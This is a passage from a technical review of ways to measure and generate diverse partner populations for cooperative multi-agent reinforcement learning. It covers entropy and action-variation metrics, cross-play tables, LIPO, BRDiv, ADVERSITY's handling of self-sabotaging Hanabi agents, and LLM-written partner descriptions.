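*PopGen* points out that population entropy is the sum of the partners' average entropy and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them. It therefore rises when partners differ more from each other or when each partner becomes more random. Four identical partners that pick each of the grid's five moves with equal probability have a population entropy of ln 5 (about 1.61), which is higher than four deterministic partners can reach even if they all choose different moves (ln 4, or about 1.39).

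The published results suggest that a bonus for population entropy can make each partner act more randomly. Overcooked has six actions, so population entropy cannexceed ln 6, or about 1.792. In the Counter Circuit layout, Zhao and colleagues measured 0.988 without the bonus and 1.791 with the two largest bonus weights. At those weights, the mean policy chose almost evenly among all six actions. The paper's video shows five pairs of agents. If these were the whole population, disagreement between them could account for at most ln 5, or about 1.609, and the partners' own randomness would have to account for the rest. Zhao and colleagues also saw more randomness in the agents' play, including one agent that threw an onion into a random spot. Reporting disagreement and randomness separately would show how much each contributes to the entropy score.

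### Averaging over pairs of partners

McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced a measure called *expected action variation*. A designer computes it in four steps:

1. Run episodes within each partner set under comparison, and draw states from them at random into one shared pool.
2. In every state in the pool, sample each partner's action many times and record how often each action occurs.
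3. For each pair of partners, add up the absolute differences between their action frequencies, halve the total, and average the result over the pool.
4. Average over all pairs in the set.

The score runs from 0 to 1. McKee and colleagues describe it as the probability that two partners drawn at random will choose different actions in the same state. That description is exact only if the partners do not randomise. Two copies of the random mover on the grid choose different moves 80 per cent of the time, but they score 0 because their action frequencies are the same.

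The next table gives scores at the grid's starting position for the two example sets and three others. "Bound for A" means the partner goes to A and starts by moving up.

| Partner set | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Population entropy | Expected action variation | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four routes to A | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.00 | 1 |
| One partner for each corner | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 4 |
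| Two copies of each corner's partner | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 4 |
| Four random movers | 0 | 1.61 | 0 | 1 |
| Four partners bound for A, one random mover | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 2 |

None of the three measures ranks the sets by the number of responses they need. The last row shows that weak partners can inflate expected action variation too. Identical random movers add nothing, but one random mover among four purposeful partners raises the score from 0 to 0.32.

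McKee and colleagues measured groups of agents that had trained together. In Overcooked, the average score was 0.15 for groups of two, 0.36 for groups of four and 0.54 for groups of eight. An average over pairs does not rise just because there are more pairs, so the agents in larger groups did act more differently from one another. In a game about steering through traffic, groups of eight scored only 0.18, so a score that is high in one game may be unremarkable in another.

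To check the measure, McKee and colleagues gave agents in an apple-picking game different preferences about how the group should share rewards. These groups scored significantly higher on the measure than groups without such preferences, while giving every agent the same preference made no significant difference. The measure therefore picks up a known source of variety, but they caution that different actions sometimes lead to the same outcome.

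Continuous actions, such as a robot's velocity, need a different distance. If two robots are each almost certain of their next velocity, the calculation in step 3 would give nearly the maximum whether those velocities differ by a millimetre per second or point in opposite directions. *System Neural Diversity* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023) uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move, at minimum, to turn one distribution into the other. For two bell curves with the same spread, it equals the distance between their centres. System neural diversity is this distance averaged over the observations collected in play, and then over all pairs of agents.

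Bettini and colleagues designed the measure for agents that act together in one team, and two of its properties make it less suitable for partner sets. First, if all the agents are equally far apart, the score does not depend on how many there are. In a navigation task where each agent had its own goal, teams of two scored 1.51 and teams of eight scored 1.43. A set with four very different kinds of partner could therefore score no higher than a set with two.

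Second, duplicates lower the score, even though they don't change a partner set's coverage. When the team grew from two to eight agents but still had only two goals, the score fell from 1.49 to 0.81. Even a partner with a new convention can lower an average over pairs. If two partners are at distance 1 from each other and a third is at distance 0.6 from both, adding the third reduces the average from 1 to 0.73.

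Bettini and colleagues compare their measure with hierarchic social entropy, which Balch introduced in 2000. Balch's measure groups agents that lie within a certain distance of one another, calculates the entropy of the group sizes, and adds up the results over all distances. In the task with separate goals, it rose from 1.51 for two agents to 5.21 for eight. In theory, adding an equal number of exact copies of every agent does not change it, but it rose slightly in the two-goal experiment because agents with the same goal did not behave identically. A designer who wants the score to grow with the number of distinct behaviours may prefer Balch's measure, but it still compares the partners' behaviour, not the responses they require from the agent.

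### Choosing which states to compare

Scores based on actions also depend on the states in which the partners are compared. Two partners from the first section turn in opposite directions at the middle cell of the top edge and otherwise act alike. Their expected action variation is 0.04 across all 625 joint positions, but 0.5 over the two moves they take to get from that cell to a corner.

Bettini and colleagues take their observations from episodes of actual play, because a policy may act arbitrarily in situations it never met in training. They note that results can vary a good deal between samples of episodes, so they use several samples. McKee and colleagues test every set on the same states, which they pool from all the sets under comparison. A set's score can therefore change when a designer adds another set to the comparison, even if its own partners stay the same.

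The measured difference between two partners also depends on who they play with. Suppose both head for corner B, but one would switch to corner A if the learner went there first. If each plays only with a copy of itself, no teammate ever tries to lead it to A, and the two appear identical. To detect such differences, a designer has to collect states with a variety of teammates, including some that try to lead.

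### Counting completed subtasks

Researchers can also describe a partner by what it gets done. In Overcooked, for example, they can count how often a team fetches an onion, fills a pot or serves a soup. Hedayatian and colleagues record these counts for every team in a partner set, scale each count to run from 0 to 10, and treat the counts for one team as a point in space. They then measure the volume of the cloud of points. The covariance matrix of the counts defines an ellipsoid around the cloud, and its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the ellipsoid's axes. The score is:

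- spread of subtasks = the sum of ln(λᵢ + 0.000001) over the five largest eigenvalues

The small constant prevents the logarithm of zero. This calculation needs only records of play, so it also works for people, whose action probabilities are unknown. (BR-Div, a determinant score covered in the next section, applies a similar idea to responses.)

The volume can change sharply for reasons that have little to do with coverage. Suppose there are only two subtasks, fetching onions and serving soup, and one partner scores 10 and 0 on them while the other scores 0 and 10. These partners require opposite roles from the learner, but their two points lie on a line, which has no area. The second eigenvalue is therefore zero, and the volume score is about −9.9, a value determined mostly by the small constant. Adding an idle partner, at 0 and 0, raises the volume score to about 5.9. That partner may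 be worth including, since the learner would have to do all the work, but most of the increase of nearly 16 comes from the three points forming a triangle. This problem is less severe in larger sets, and most of the sets Hedayatian and colleagues measured had 36 agents.

The measure also depends on which events the designer counts. On the grid, counting arrivals at each corner gives the result a designer would want: partners who take four different routes to A show no spread, while partners who go to four different corners do. If the designer counts moves in each direction instead, the four routes to A differ again. Counts also leave out where and when things happen. Two chefs who each put five onions in a pot have the same count, even if one always uses the left pot and the other the right.

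Hedayatian and colleagues calculated two other scores from the same teams. One adds each team's return to its list of counts, and the other is the variance of the returns, which measures how much the teams differ in skill. Sets that include partners saved early in training tend to vary widely in skill. In the comparison, the set with the widest spread of subtasks had the smallest variance in skill. A claim that one set is "more diverse" than another may therefore depend on which score its author used.

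### Filling an archive of behaviours

Quality-diversity algorithms search for many good solutions that behave differently. The user chooses a few features of behaviour and divides the range of each into intervals, which form a grid of cells called an archive. The algorithm places each solution it finds in the cell that matches its behaviour and keeps only the best solution in each cell. The number of filled cells measures variety. The *QD-score*, the sum of the returns of all solutions in the archive, combines variety with quality.

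Hedayatian and colleagues described Overcooked teams by three counts: onions picked up, dishes picked up, and ingredients put in the pot. They capped each count at 10 and divided its range into 10 intervals, which gives 1,000 cells. They started the search from a trained agent and changed only the last layer of its network. In each round they tried variations on promising teams and swapped partners between existing teams, until they had evaluated 25,000 candidates.

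The QD-score is a total, so many barely competent teams can score as high as a few strong ones. For example, a hundred cells with a return of 1 each give the same score as ten cells with a return of 10 each. Using narrower intervals creates more cells, which can raise both the number of filled cells and the QD-score without any new behaviour.

The cells may also separate partners that a learner can treat alike, or combine partners that it must treat differently. A team that picks up three onions and a team that picks up four go in different cells, though the learner may be able to respond to both in the same way. Two teams with the same three counts share a cell even if they use different pots or hand over dishes in different places. The archive then keeps only the team with the higher return, so the other team's convention is lost. In the grid example, if the archive has one cell for each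 final corner, the partners that take four routes to A fill one cell, and the partners that go to four different corners fill four. If it has one cell for each first step, the four routes fill four cells and the four corners fill only two.

### Comparing written descriptions

*PopGen* has a large language model write descriptions of possible partners and measures how different the descriptions are, so no one has to choose features by hand. It compares descriptions because a person would describe two chefs the same way if both only carry onions, whatever paths they take through the kitchen.

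An embedding model converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each embedding is a vector of length 1, so the distance between two embeddings e and f is √(2(1 − e·f)), where e·f is their dot product. The diversity of a set is the average distance over all pairs. The calculation needs no episodes or trained policies, so a designer can compare possible partner sets before building any of them.

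A language model can easily score well by writing nonsense, so *PopGen* also scores quality. A second language model grades each description from 0 to 5 on relevance to the game, on realism (whether a real player might plausibly play this way) and on specificity, for a total out of 15. To get both diversity and quality, PopGen generates descriptions in two stages:

1. It asks the model for about twice as many descriptions as it needs, in batches, and tells the model to state a probability for each one. Asking for probabilities, a technique called Verbalized Sampling, encourages the model to include less obvious answers.
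2. It gives all the candidates back to the model, which merges duplicates and keeps the best.

The paper compared this method with three others. Each method wrote 30 descriptions for each game, and the paper averaged the scores over four games:

| Method | Diversity | Quality, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent requests, one description each | 0.446 | 14.45 |
| Verbalized Sampling alone | 0.726 | 12.03 |
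| PopGen | 0.728 | 12.74 |

PopGen's descriptions were 63 per cent more diverse than those from independent requests, but their quality was about 12 per cent lower. If all the pairs in a set were equally far apart, the dot product for each pair would be about 0.73 for PopGen and 0.90 for independent requests, where 1 means identical. PopGen did better than Verbalized Sampling because its second stage improved quality without reducing diversity. Generating four times as many candidates as needed was no better overall than generating twice as many.

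The fourth method was SemDiv, which Li, Yuan and colleagues published in 2025. It has the model write one description at a time and shows it all the earlier ones, so that each new description can differ from them. In the *PopGen* paper's comparison, PopGen scored 30 per cent higher than SemDiv on diversity and 6 per cent lower on quality. *PopGen* suggests that earlier answers in a conversation tend to keep later ones close to the same themes.

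These scores depend on the models that produce them. The generator, the embedding model and the quality judge all came from Google's Gemini family, and a different embedding model could give different distances. The distance between two descriptions also may not match how different the required responses are. "Always go to the top-left corner" and "always go to the top-right corner" differ by one word and probably have similar embeddings, yet they call for different responses. Two long descriptions of different routes to the same corner may have embeddings that are further apart. The paper did not test whether more distant descriptions call for more different responses.

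### Checking that a partner follows its description

A partner's description is useful for training only if the partner behaves as described. In PopGen, a language model writes each partner as a short program that chooses actions. PopGen runs the program from several starting positions and passes the game states and screenshots to a model that can read images. That model classifies each episode by whether the play fits the description. The share of episodes that fit is the partner's *adherence*. If adherence is too low, another model describes what went wrong, and the model that wrote the program revises it. After at most five attempts, PopGen keeps the version with the highest adherence.

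After the rewriting, more episodes matched the partners' descriptions. From the starting positions used during rewriting, average adherence rose from 57 per cent on the first attempt to 80 per cent on the best. From ten starting positions not used in rewriting, it rose from 57 to 66 per cent, so about a third of those episodes still did not match. Partners with very different descriptions may therefore play more alike than their text scores suggest. A designer can check this by applying one of the action or subtask measures to the finished partners.

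SemDiv instead has a language model write a reward function for each description, then uses reinforcement learning to train a partner policy to maximise that reward. Given the same descriptions, these policies averaged 43 per cent adherence from the new starting positions, compared with 66 per cent for programs. The gap was widest in Level-Based Foraging, at 12.5 per cent against 61 per cent. A policy can earn a high reward without showing the intended behaviour, and small changes in the reward often do little to change which of a few discrete actions the policy prefers. Writing a program took about 8 seconds on average, compared with 48 minutes to train a policy.

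The adherence check is somewhat lenient, because its instructions allow the judging model to accept an episode if the partner clearly tried to follow its description but the game or its teammate prevented it. In each game, the partner under test played with only one scripted teammate, so a high score does not show that it will keep to its description with a learner that behaves differently.

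## Measuring whether partners call for different responses

An evaluator can train a response to each partner and then test each response with the other partners. The difference in return measures how much a learner would lose by treating two partners alike. This takes more compute than comparing the partners' behaviour.

### Building and reading a cross-play table

For partners σ₁ to σ_K, the designer takes three steps:

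1. Train a response πᵢ to each partner σᵢ, using that partner alone.
2. Play every response with every partner for many episodes, and average the returns.
3. Enter the average, J(πᵢ, σⱼ), in row i and column j of a table.

The result is a *cross-play table*. Its diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds each partner's return with the response trained for it. Ten partners require ten training runs and 100 pairings.

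The next table uses the corner payoffs for four partners, two of which reach A by different routes.

| Response trained with | Partner to A, top edge | Partner to A, left side | Partner to B | Partner to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner to A, top edge | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Partner to A, left side | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Partner to B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Partner to C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Each column shows what each response earns with one partner. In the first two columns, the responses trained with the two A partners both earn 10, so either response is enough for both partners. These partners differ only superficially, in the sense that Rahman and colleagues (2022) use. In the last column, C's own response earns 8 and the others earn 6, so a learner without C's response loses 2. The loss is larger, 4, when a learner uses C's response with a partner that goes to A.

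A single low entry does not prove that two partners need different responses. Suppose a fifth partner follows the learner to any corner. Going to A and going to B are both best responses to it, so training may produce either one. If the learner is trained to go to B, it earns 0 with a partner that always goes to A, even though going to A would earn 10 with both partners.

A safer summary is the smallest set of rows that includes, for every column, an entry within a chosen tolerance of that column's best. In the table above, this takes three rows with no tolerance and two with a tolerance of 2. The count is an upper limit on how many different responses the partners call for, because a response outside the table may suit several of them. For example, if the agents can see each other, following the partner works with all four, but training only with a partner that goes to A doesn't require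 an agent to learn to follow.

The table can also show that a response needs more training. If another entry in a column exceeds the diagonal entry by more than sampling error, the response on the diagonal is not a best response.

A cross-play table can reveal duplicate partners but not missing conventions. In the original corner game, Rahman and colleagues show a set from one of their comparison methods in which several partners headed for the same corner. The table showed this overlap because some responses worked with more than one partner. But a reader would have to know the game to notice that no partner went to the upper-left or bottom-right corner.

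### Using the table as a training objective

Several methods generate partners by rewarding high returns on the diagonal and penalising high returns elsewhere. They usually train each partner and its response together to save computation, so the diagonal holds self-play returns, which may be lower than the returns a true best response would earn.

*Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2023) introduced LIPO, which trains a group of two-player teams. Each team learns to do well when its members play together and badly when they play with members of other teams. The justification is a proof that incompatible policies cannot be similar. However, different policies can still be compatible, as the two routes to A show.

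Rahman, Cui and Stone compare LIPO with BRDiv, the method of Rahman and colleagues (2022), by writing both as scores for a cross-play table:

- LIPO, summed form = sum of the diagonal − α × sum of all other entries
- BRDiv = sum of the diagonal + α × sum of the gaps between each other entry and the two diagonal entries in its row and column

The weight α sets how much incompatibility counts, and the original BRDiv paper fixes it at 1. Four partners give 12 off-diagonal entries, because response i with partner j and response j with partner i are separate entries.

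For the four different corners, the cross-play table is the same as the payoff table. Its diagonal adds up to 10 + 10 + 8 + 8 = 36, and its other entries add up to 48. If the set instead has two partners for A and two for B, the diagonal adds up to 40. Each response also earns 10 with the other partner of the same kind and 0 with the remaining two, so the other entries add up to 40 as well.

| Partner set | Diagonal | Other entries | LIPO, summed form | BRDiv |
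|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 36 | 48 | 36 − 48α | 36 + 120α |
| A, A, B, B | 40 | 40 | 40 − 40α | 40 + 160α |

The duplicates score higher than the four corners by 4 + 8α under LIPO and by 4 + 40α under BRDiv, so they rank first for every α ≥ 0, even though they leave out two of the four responses. The full set scores lower because C and D earn 8 instead of 10 and because their responses still earn 6 with partners at A and B. In the plain version of the game, where every corner earns 1 and mismatches earn 0, LIPO gives the four corners 4 and the duplicates 4 − 4α, so the full set scores higher for any positive α.

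Raising α creates another problem for the summed form of LIPO. If all four responses go to A and all four partners go to B, every return is 0 and so is the score. Once α exceeds 1, that useless set scores higher than both sets in the table. Rahman, Cui and Stone ran into this problem when large weights produced partners that did badly even with their own responses, and they settled on a weight of 0.25 for this game. BRDiv is less vulnerable because it gives the diagonal more weight. With four partners, each diagonal entry has a weight of 1 + 6α and every other entry has a weight of −2α.

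The impossibility result for LIPO depends on summing all the cross-play returns. On a poster about the method, Charakorn and colleagues instead have each team maximise its self-play return minus α times its *highest* cross-play return. Suppose three teams already go to A, B and D. A fourth team scores 8 − 6α if it goes to C and 10 − 10α if it copies A, so C scores higher when α exceeds 0.5. The impossibility result therefore does not apply to this version, though the user still has to find a suitable α.

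Redundancy also seems to occur in larger games. Charakorn and colleagues' project page for LIPO lists the preferred recipes of eight teams from one training run in a multi-recipe version of Overcooked. Two teams prefer chopped lettuce and two others prefer tomato and carrot salad, although teams that make the same dish may divide the work differently.

Training all the teams at once can also be unstable, according to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025). CoMeDi avoids this by training one agent at a time and keeping the earlier ones fixed.

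### Why separate constraints exclude duplicates

L-BRDiv instead requires every diagonal entry to exceed each other entry in its row and column by a margin. To see why this helps, compare the gaps along each row:

- In the set with duplicates, every row has gaps of 0, 10 and 10, which add up to 20.
- With four different corners, the rows for A and B have gaps of 10, 4 and 4, which add up to 18.
- The rows for C and D have gaps of 8, 2 and 2, which add up to 12.

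When the gaps are summed, two gaps of 10 can make up for a gap of 0, but when each gap has its own constraint, the gap of 0 fails however large the others are. A designer scoring a finished set can apply the same idea by reporting the smallest gap, which is 0 for the duplicates and 2 for the four corners.

Comparisons along rows have the side effect of penalising weak partners. Suppose a partner reaches B in half of its episodes and otherwise stays in the centre, where the team earns nothing. Going to B earns 5 with this partner, while going to C or D earns 3 and going to A earns 0. If no other partner in the set goes to B, this one calls for a response that the others do not. But going to B earns 6 with a partner at C, more than the 5 it earns with this partner, so L-BRDiv's row constraint fails. Only comparisons down a column test whether partners need different responses, so a designer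 who wants to keep weak partners should report the smallest gap down the columns.

Rahman and colleagues (2022) saw the effects of favouring skilled partners in Simple Cooking, a two-chef game. BRDiv's partners and their responses typically finished the dish in 17 to 20 steps. The comparison methods that did best with hand-written test partners had produced slower partners, which took at least 30 steps and sometimes stopped working or kept moving an item back and forth. Many of the test partners could do only part of the job, and learners trained with the slower partners were better prepared to do the rest. Rahman and colleagues conclude that BRDiv does not produce the range of skill that real teammates may have.

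### Partners that sabotage play with strangers

Self-sabotage also gives a partner low cross-play returns. In a shorter version of the secret patterns described earlier, four partners each need a different first move from the learner (up, down, left or right) before they will go to A. After any other first move, the team earns nothing. If we ignore the small loss from detours, the cross-play table has 10 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else.

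This set scores 40 under LIPO at any weight and 40 + 240α under BRDiv, and its smallest gap is 10. Returns in this game range from 0 to 10, so no set can do better on any of these measures. Yet all four partners go to the same corner, so a learner trained with them learns four passwords but only one place to meet.

Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, found this behaviour in a simplified version of LIPO. They trained new agents to differ from an existing Hanabi agent. Each new agent played three quarters of its games with itself for the normal reward, and the rest with the existing agent for a reversed reward, so that losing points counted as a gain. The new agents learned to recognise when they were not playing with themselves and then lost on purpose.

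To measure sabotage, Cui and colleagues counted how often an agent played a card that it could tell was unplayable. The new agents did this an average of 1.14 to 2.36 times per game with the agents they were trained to differ from. They did it 1.57 times per game with other agents, which their training gave them no reason to oppose. The count works only in Hanabi and misses some cases. Agents trained to differ from a bot that prefers hints about colour had the lowest count, partly because they played cards they had no hints about, which is a bad move but not provably sabotage.

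In other games, a designer can look for sabotage by adding outside agents to the cross-play table. A partner with an unusual convention should still do reasonably well with agents that use a similar one, while a saboteur does badly with nearly everyone. On the grid, an ordinary partner that goes to A earns 10 with any agent that goes there. A partner with a password earns 10 with such an agent only if that agent happens to make the right first move. Low scores with everyone suggest sabotage but don't prove it, because they can also come from a fragile policy that fails after any surprise.

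### How ADVERSITY discourages sabotage

Cui and colleagues designed a method called ADVERSITY to find agents that are incompatible with an existing agent without sabotaging play. It prevents the new agent from working out which partner it has, by choosing the partner afresh at every move:

1. The new agent chooses an action in a game of Hanabi.
2. With probability λ, the algorithm assumes that its partner is the existing agent, and that this agent's conventions explain all the earlier moves. Otherwise, it assumes that the partner is the new agent itself.
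3. It draws a possible set of hidden cards that fits the record of play under that assumption, applies the action, and lets the assumed partner reply.
4. It counts the resulting rewards as normal if the partner is the new agent, and reverses them if it is the existing agent.
5. The real game continues with the new agent's action but without the imagined reply.

Suppose λ is 0.25, its value at the start of training. An action that loses the team a point with either partner has an expected value of 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = −0.5, so training discourages it. A hint that gains a point with the new agent but loses one with the existing agent, which misreads it, has an expected value of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 1. Training therefore favours actions that the two agents interpret differently over actions that lose points with both.

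When the assumed partner is the new agent, ADVERSITY interprets past moves as if an earlier version of that agent had made them, starting with a player that moves at random. This discourages the new agent from inventing arbitrary signals. The technique comes from off-belief learning (OBL), a way of training Hanabi agents without such signals. ADVERSITY repeats the process over seven levels, reducing λ to zero along the way.

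The next table compares the two methods when the existing agent is Rank Bot, which favours hints about card numbers. The other outside agents are Color Bot, which favours hints about colour; Clone Bot, which learned from records of human play; and an agent trained with OBL.

| Training method | With itself | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot | OBL agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed reward for whole games | 23.70 | 0.00 | 1.09 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
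| ADVERSITY | 24.33 | 2.21 | 19.84 | 9.95 | 20.57 |

Both new agents score well with themselves and fail with Rank Bot, so those two columns don't distinguish them. The other three columns do, because ADVERSITY's agent works well with Color Bot and the OBL agent. The sabotage count also supports this distinction, since ADVERSITY's agents knowingly played unplayable cards at most 0.10 times per game on average. Agents trained separately with ADVERSITY to differ from Rank Bot also averaged 24.09 points when paired with one another, compared with 0.64 for agents trained with the simpler method.

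ADVERSITY requires a game in which players take turns and see each other's actions, so it cannot be used directly on the corner game. Its basic score can still be calculated there as 0.75 times the self-play return minus 0.25 times the return with the existing partner. If the existing partner goes to A, a new one scores 7.5 for going to B, 5 for copying A, and 4.5 for going to C or D. One run would find B, and finding C and D would take more runs with other existing partners. Cui and colleagues say that the method could build a large set by repeatedly training new agents to score poorly with earlier ones, but that the amount of computation required makes this difficult.

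ADVERSITY also needs hidden information, because it works by reinterpreting what the players cannot see. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) points out this limitation and introduces CoMeDi, whose remedy, rewarding cooperation after a mismatch, does not need hidden information.

### Whether to keep partners that sabotage

Cui and colleagues exclude saboteurs because they consider them bad players rather than players with a different style. They do not want an agent to adapt to such partners, and a test with many of them would be a poor measure of how well the agent coordinates.

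Rahman, Cui and Stone would keep saboteurs as possible teammates, but accept that they are hard to learn from, because the learner earns a high return only if it finds the right sequence of actions by chance. They list ways of discouraging sabotage as future work. Charakorn and colleagues warn on their poster that LIPO's agents might refuse to go along with a human user, but suggest that a learner trained with these agents would become more willing to comply with its partner. They had not yet tested this idea.

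Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, propose a rule between these positions, which accepts a partner if its policy is a best response to at least one possible teammate. The rule excludes a partner that always takes an action that loses a point whatever the learner does, as long as a better action is available. It allows a partner that fails with the current learner but would do as well as possible with a different one.

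Their training method gives each partner a helper called a manipulator. The partner learns only to earn a high return with its manipulator, so it never gets a reward for failing. The manipulator learns to lead the partner towards a convention that does badly with the other partners. After training, the designer discards the manipulators. Lauffer and colleagues report that the method eliminated the sabotage seen in earlier methods.

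As a definition, however, their rule does not exclude passwords. A partner that goes to A only after the learner moves up is a best response to a learner that always moves up first, because what the partner would do after another first move does not affect its return with that learner. A designer who relies on the rule should therefore still test the finished partners with outside agents.

Under the coverage criterion, each password needs its own response, but including many partners with passwords leaves less room in a limited set for ordinary conventions. It is better to remove these partners from a small set unless there is reason to expect such teammates in deployment.

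### Comparing the responses by what they do

*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) chooses partners for testing using a score called BR-Div, which is different from the BRDiv objective above. BR-Div measures how much the best responses to the partners differ in the events that occur during play, such as putting an onion in a pot. The designer still has to train a best response to each partner, but does not have to play every response with every partner.

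The calculation has three steps:

1. For each partner i, play its response with it and record the average number of times each event occurs. This gives a list of counts, θᵢ.
2. Form a matrix K in which Kᵢⱼ is the dot product θᵢ · θⱼ, found by multiplying matching counts and adding up the results.
3. Calculate BR-Div = det(K), the determinant of the matrix.

Suppose the two events are adding an onion and serving a soup. One response has counts of (3, 1) and another has (1, 3). Each list's dot product with itself is 9 + 1 = 10, and their dot product with each other is 3 + 3 = 6. The determinant of the matrix of these dot products is 10 × 10 − 6 × 6 = 64. This is the square of the area of the parallelogram the two lists span, so it shrinks as the lists point in more similar directions.

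| Event counts of the responses | BR-Div |
|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 64 |
| (3, 1) and (3, 2) | 9 |
| (3, 1) and (3, 1) | 0 |
| (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) | 0 |
| (8, 4) and (4, 8) | 2,304 |

Wang and colleagues generate many candidate partners and use this score to choose a smaller set. There are usually too many subsets to check them all. For example, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 partners from 100. They therefore use a *determinantal point process*, which draws subsets at random with probabilities proportional to their determinants. They repeat the draw and keep the subset with the highest score. Suppose the candidate responses are (3, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 2). The determinant is 64 for the first and second candidates, 9 for the first and third, and 49 for the second and third. A single draw would pick these pairs about 52, 7 and 40 per cent of the time, respectively.

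Choosing partners by BR-Div produced a set that called for more diverse responses than choosing the same number by the partners' own event counts. This is partly true by construction, since the comparison measured diversity with the same determinant that BR-Div maximises.

BR-Div is better suited to choosing a fixed number of partners than to judging whether a set is varied enough. One duplicate response reduces the score of the whole set to zero, even if the other responses cover everything. The score is also zero whenever there are more partners than types of event, so with 20 types of event, every set of 21 partners scores zero, however varied it is. In the fourth row of the table, adding a third response lowers the score from 64 to 0 for this reason, although the set still contains the first two.

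The score also grows with the length of the lists as vectors, so it favours busy responses. The last pair in the table scores 36 times as high as the first, even though its two lists point in more similar directions. Dividing each list by its length before forming the matrix removes this effect and changes the scores to 0.64 for the first pair and 0.36 for the last, but scores of zero remain zero.

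The choice of events matters as much here as it does when counting subtasks. If the designer counts arrivals at each corner, BR-Div is 1 for the four different corners and 0 for the set with duplicates. It is also 0 for the four partners with passwords, since all their responses end at A. If the designer counts first moves instead, BR-Div for those four partners is 1. BR-Div is computed without testing any response with another partner, so two responses can count as different even when either would have worked with both partners.

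## Deciding when to stop adding partners

A cross-play table does not show which conventions are missing, so a good score does not mean that a partner set is complete. Yuan and colleagues argue that nobody can determine in advance how many partners a learner needs. Their method, Macop (multi-agent compatible policy learning), alternates between generating partners and training the learner, and stops when it can no longer find partners with which the learner does badly.

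### Whether the number can be known in advance

Yuan and colleagues reason that there are too many possible partners to list, so a designer who picks a few representative ones may accidentally leave some out. Any fixed size for the partner set is therefore a guess.

In a finite environment with a maximum episode length, the learner's deterministic policies are a finite coverage set, so a designer never needs more than one partner for each policy. In the one-shot corner game, this upper limit is four, which is also the exact number needed. But the limit quickly becomes too large to be useful. For three moves from the centre of the grid, it is 5^31, and a computer that trained the learner with a billion partners every second would need about 150,000 years to get through them.

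The number of partners required may be far smaller, but it depends on the game and on the shortfall the designer will accept. In the corner game, accepting a shortfall of 2 reduces the number from four to two, while on the grid, partners with secret patterns can raise it sharply. The argument still holds only on practical grounds, because working out the number is infeasible for any sizeable game.

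### A result from competitive games

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) presents a theory that links the number of training opponents to the structure of a competitive game. The paper studies games such as Go and StarCraft II, and pictures a game's strategies as a spinning top. A strategy's height on the top is its overall strength, and the width at that height represents the number of cycles among strategies of similar strength. In a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, each strategy beats one neighbour and loses to the other. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviews describes the best and worst classes of strategy as much smaller than those in the middle.

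An agent that trains only against its latest opponent can go round a cycle of strategies indefinitely without getting stronger. If it has to beat every strategy in the cycle, going round no longer helps. Wider parts of the top therefore call for more opponents. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reached a compatible conclusion, that training for games like chess requires large and diverse populations. It used a form of fictitious play with limited memory, in which each new strategy responds to a limited number of earlier ones.

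This reasoning doesn't carry over directly to cooperative games, because such cycles cannot arise when both agents receive the same reward. If two teammates take turns switching to a better response, their shared return rises with every switch, so they can never return to an earlier pair of policies. Cooperative learners instead need varied partners because several conventions can work equally well.

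Cooperative games can also have a different shape, with more variety among the best conventions than among weaker ones. In the lever game of Hu and colleagues, for example, nine of the ten levers tie for the highest reward. A cooperative learner also cannot ignore weak strategies once it has become strong. A chess player who can beat grandmasters will usually beat beginners, but a skilled cook may still work badly with a kitchen partner who can only carry onions.

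### When two partners count as similar

Macop avoids counting partners by looking only for those that differ from the ones it already has. For two partners σ and σ′, it compares the probabilities that each would make its side's moves in a given trajectory:

- dissimilarity = the largest value, over all trajectories, of |1 − (probability under σ′ ÷ probability under σ)|

Two partners are *ε-similar* if their dissimilarity is at most ε, a number between 0 and 1. The definition does not depend on the learner, because the probabilities of the learner's moves and the game's responses are the same for both partners and cancel out.

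Yuan and colleagues prove that similar partners earn similar returns with the same learner. If σ and σ′ are ε-similar and returns lie between 0 and 1, then for every learner policy π:

- (1 − ε) × J(π, σ) ≤ J(π, σ′) ≤ (1 + ε) × J(π, σ)

This holds because an expected return is the sum of every trajectory's return times its probability. Replacing σ with σ′ multiplies each probability by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so the expected return changes by a factor in the same range. The argument works for any scale of returns as long as none are negative, so in a game with penalties, a designer would first have to add a constant to every return.

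In the one-shot corner game, suppose σ goes to A 55 per cent of the time and to each other corner 15 per cent of the time, and σ′ goes to A 52 per cent of the time and to each other corner 16 per cent of the time. The ratios are 0.945 for A and 1.067 for the other corners, so the dissimilarity is 0.067. A learner that goes to A earns 7.3 with σ. By the theorem, its return with σ′ is between 6.81 and 7.79, and the actual figure is 7.12.

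The theorem also implies that partners σ and σ′ are not ε-similar if the learner's return with σ′ is less than (1 − ε) times its return with σ. For example, a learner that goes to A earns 10 with a partner at A and 6 with a partner at C, so these partners are not ε-similar for any ε below 0.4. Macop relies on this corollary to infer that a new partner differs from all the old ones if it does badly with a learner that does well with them.

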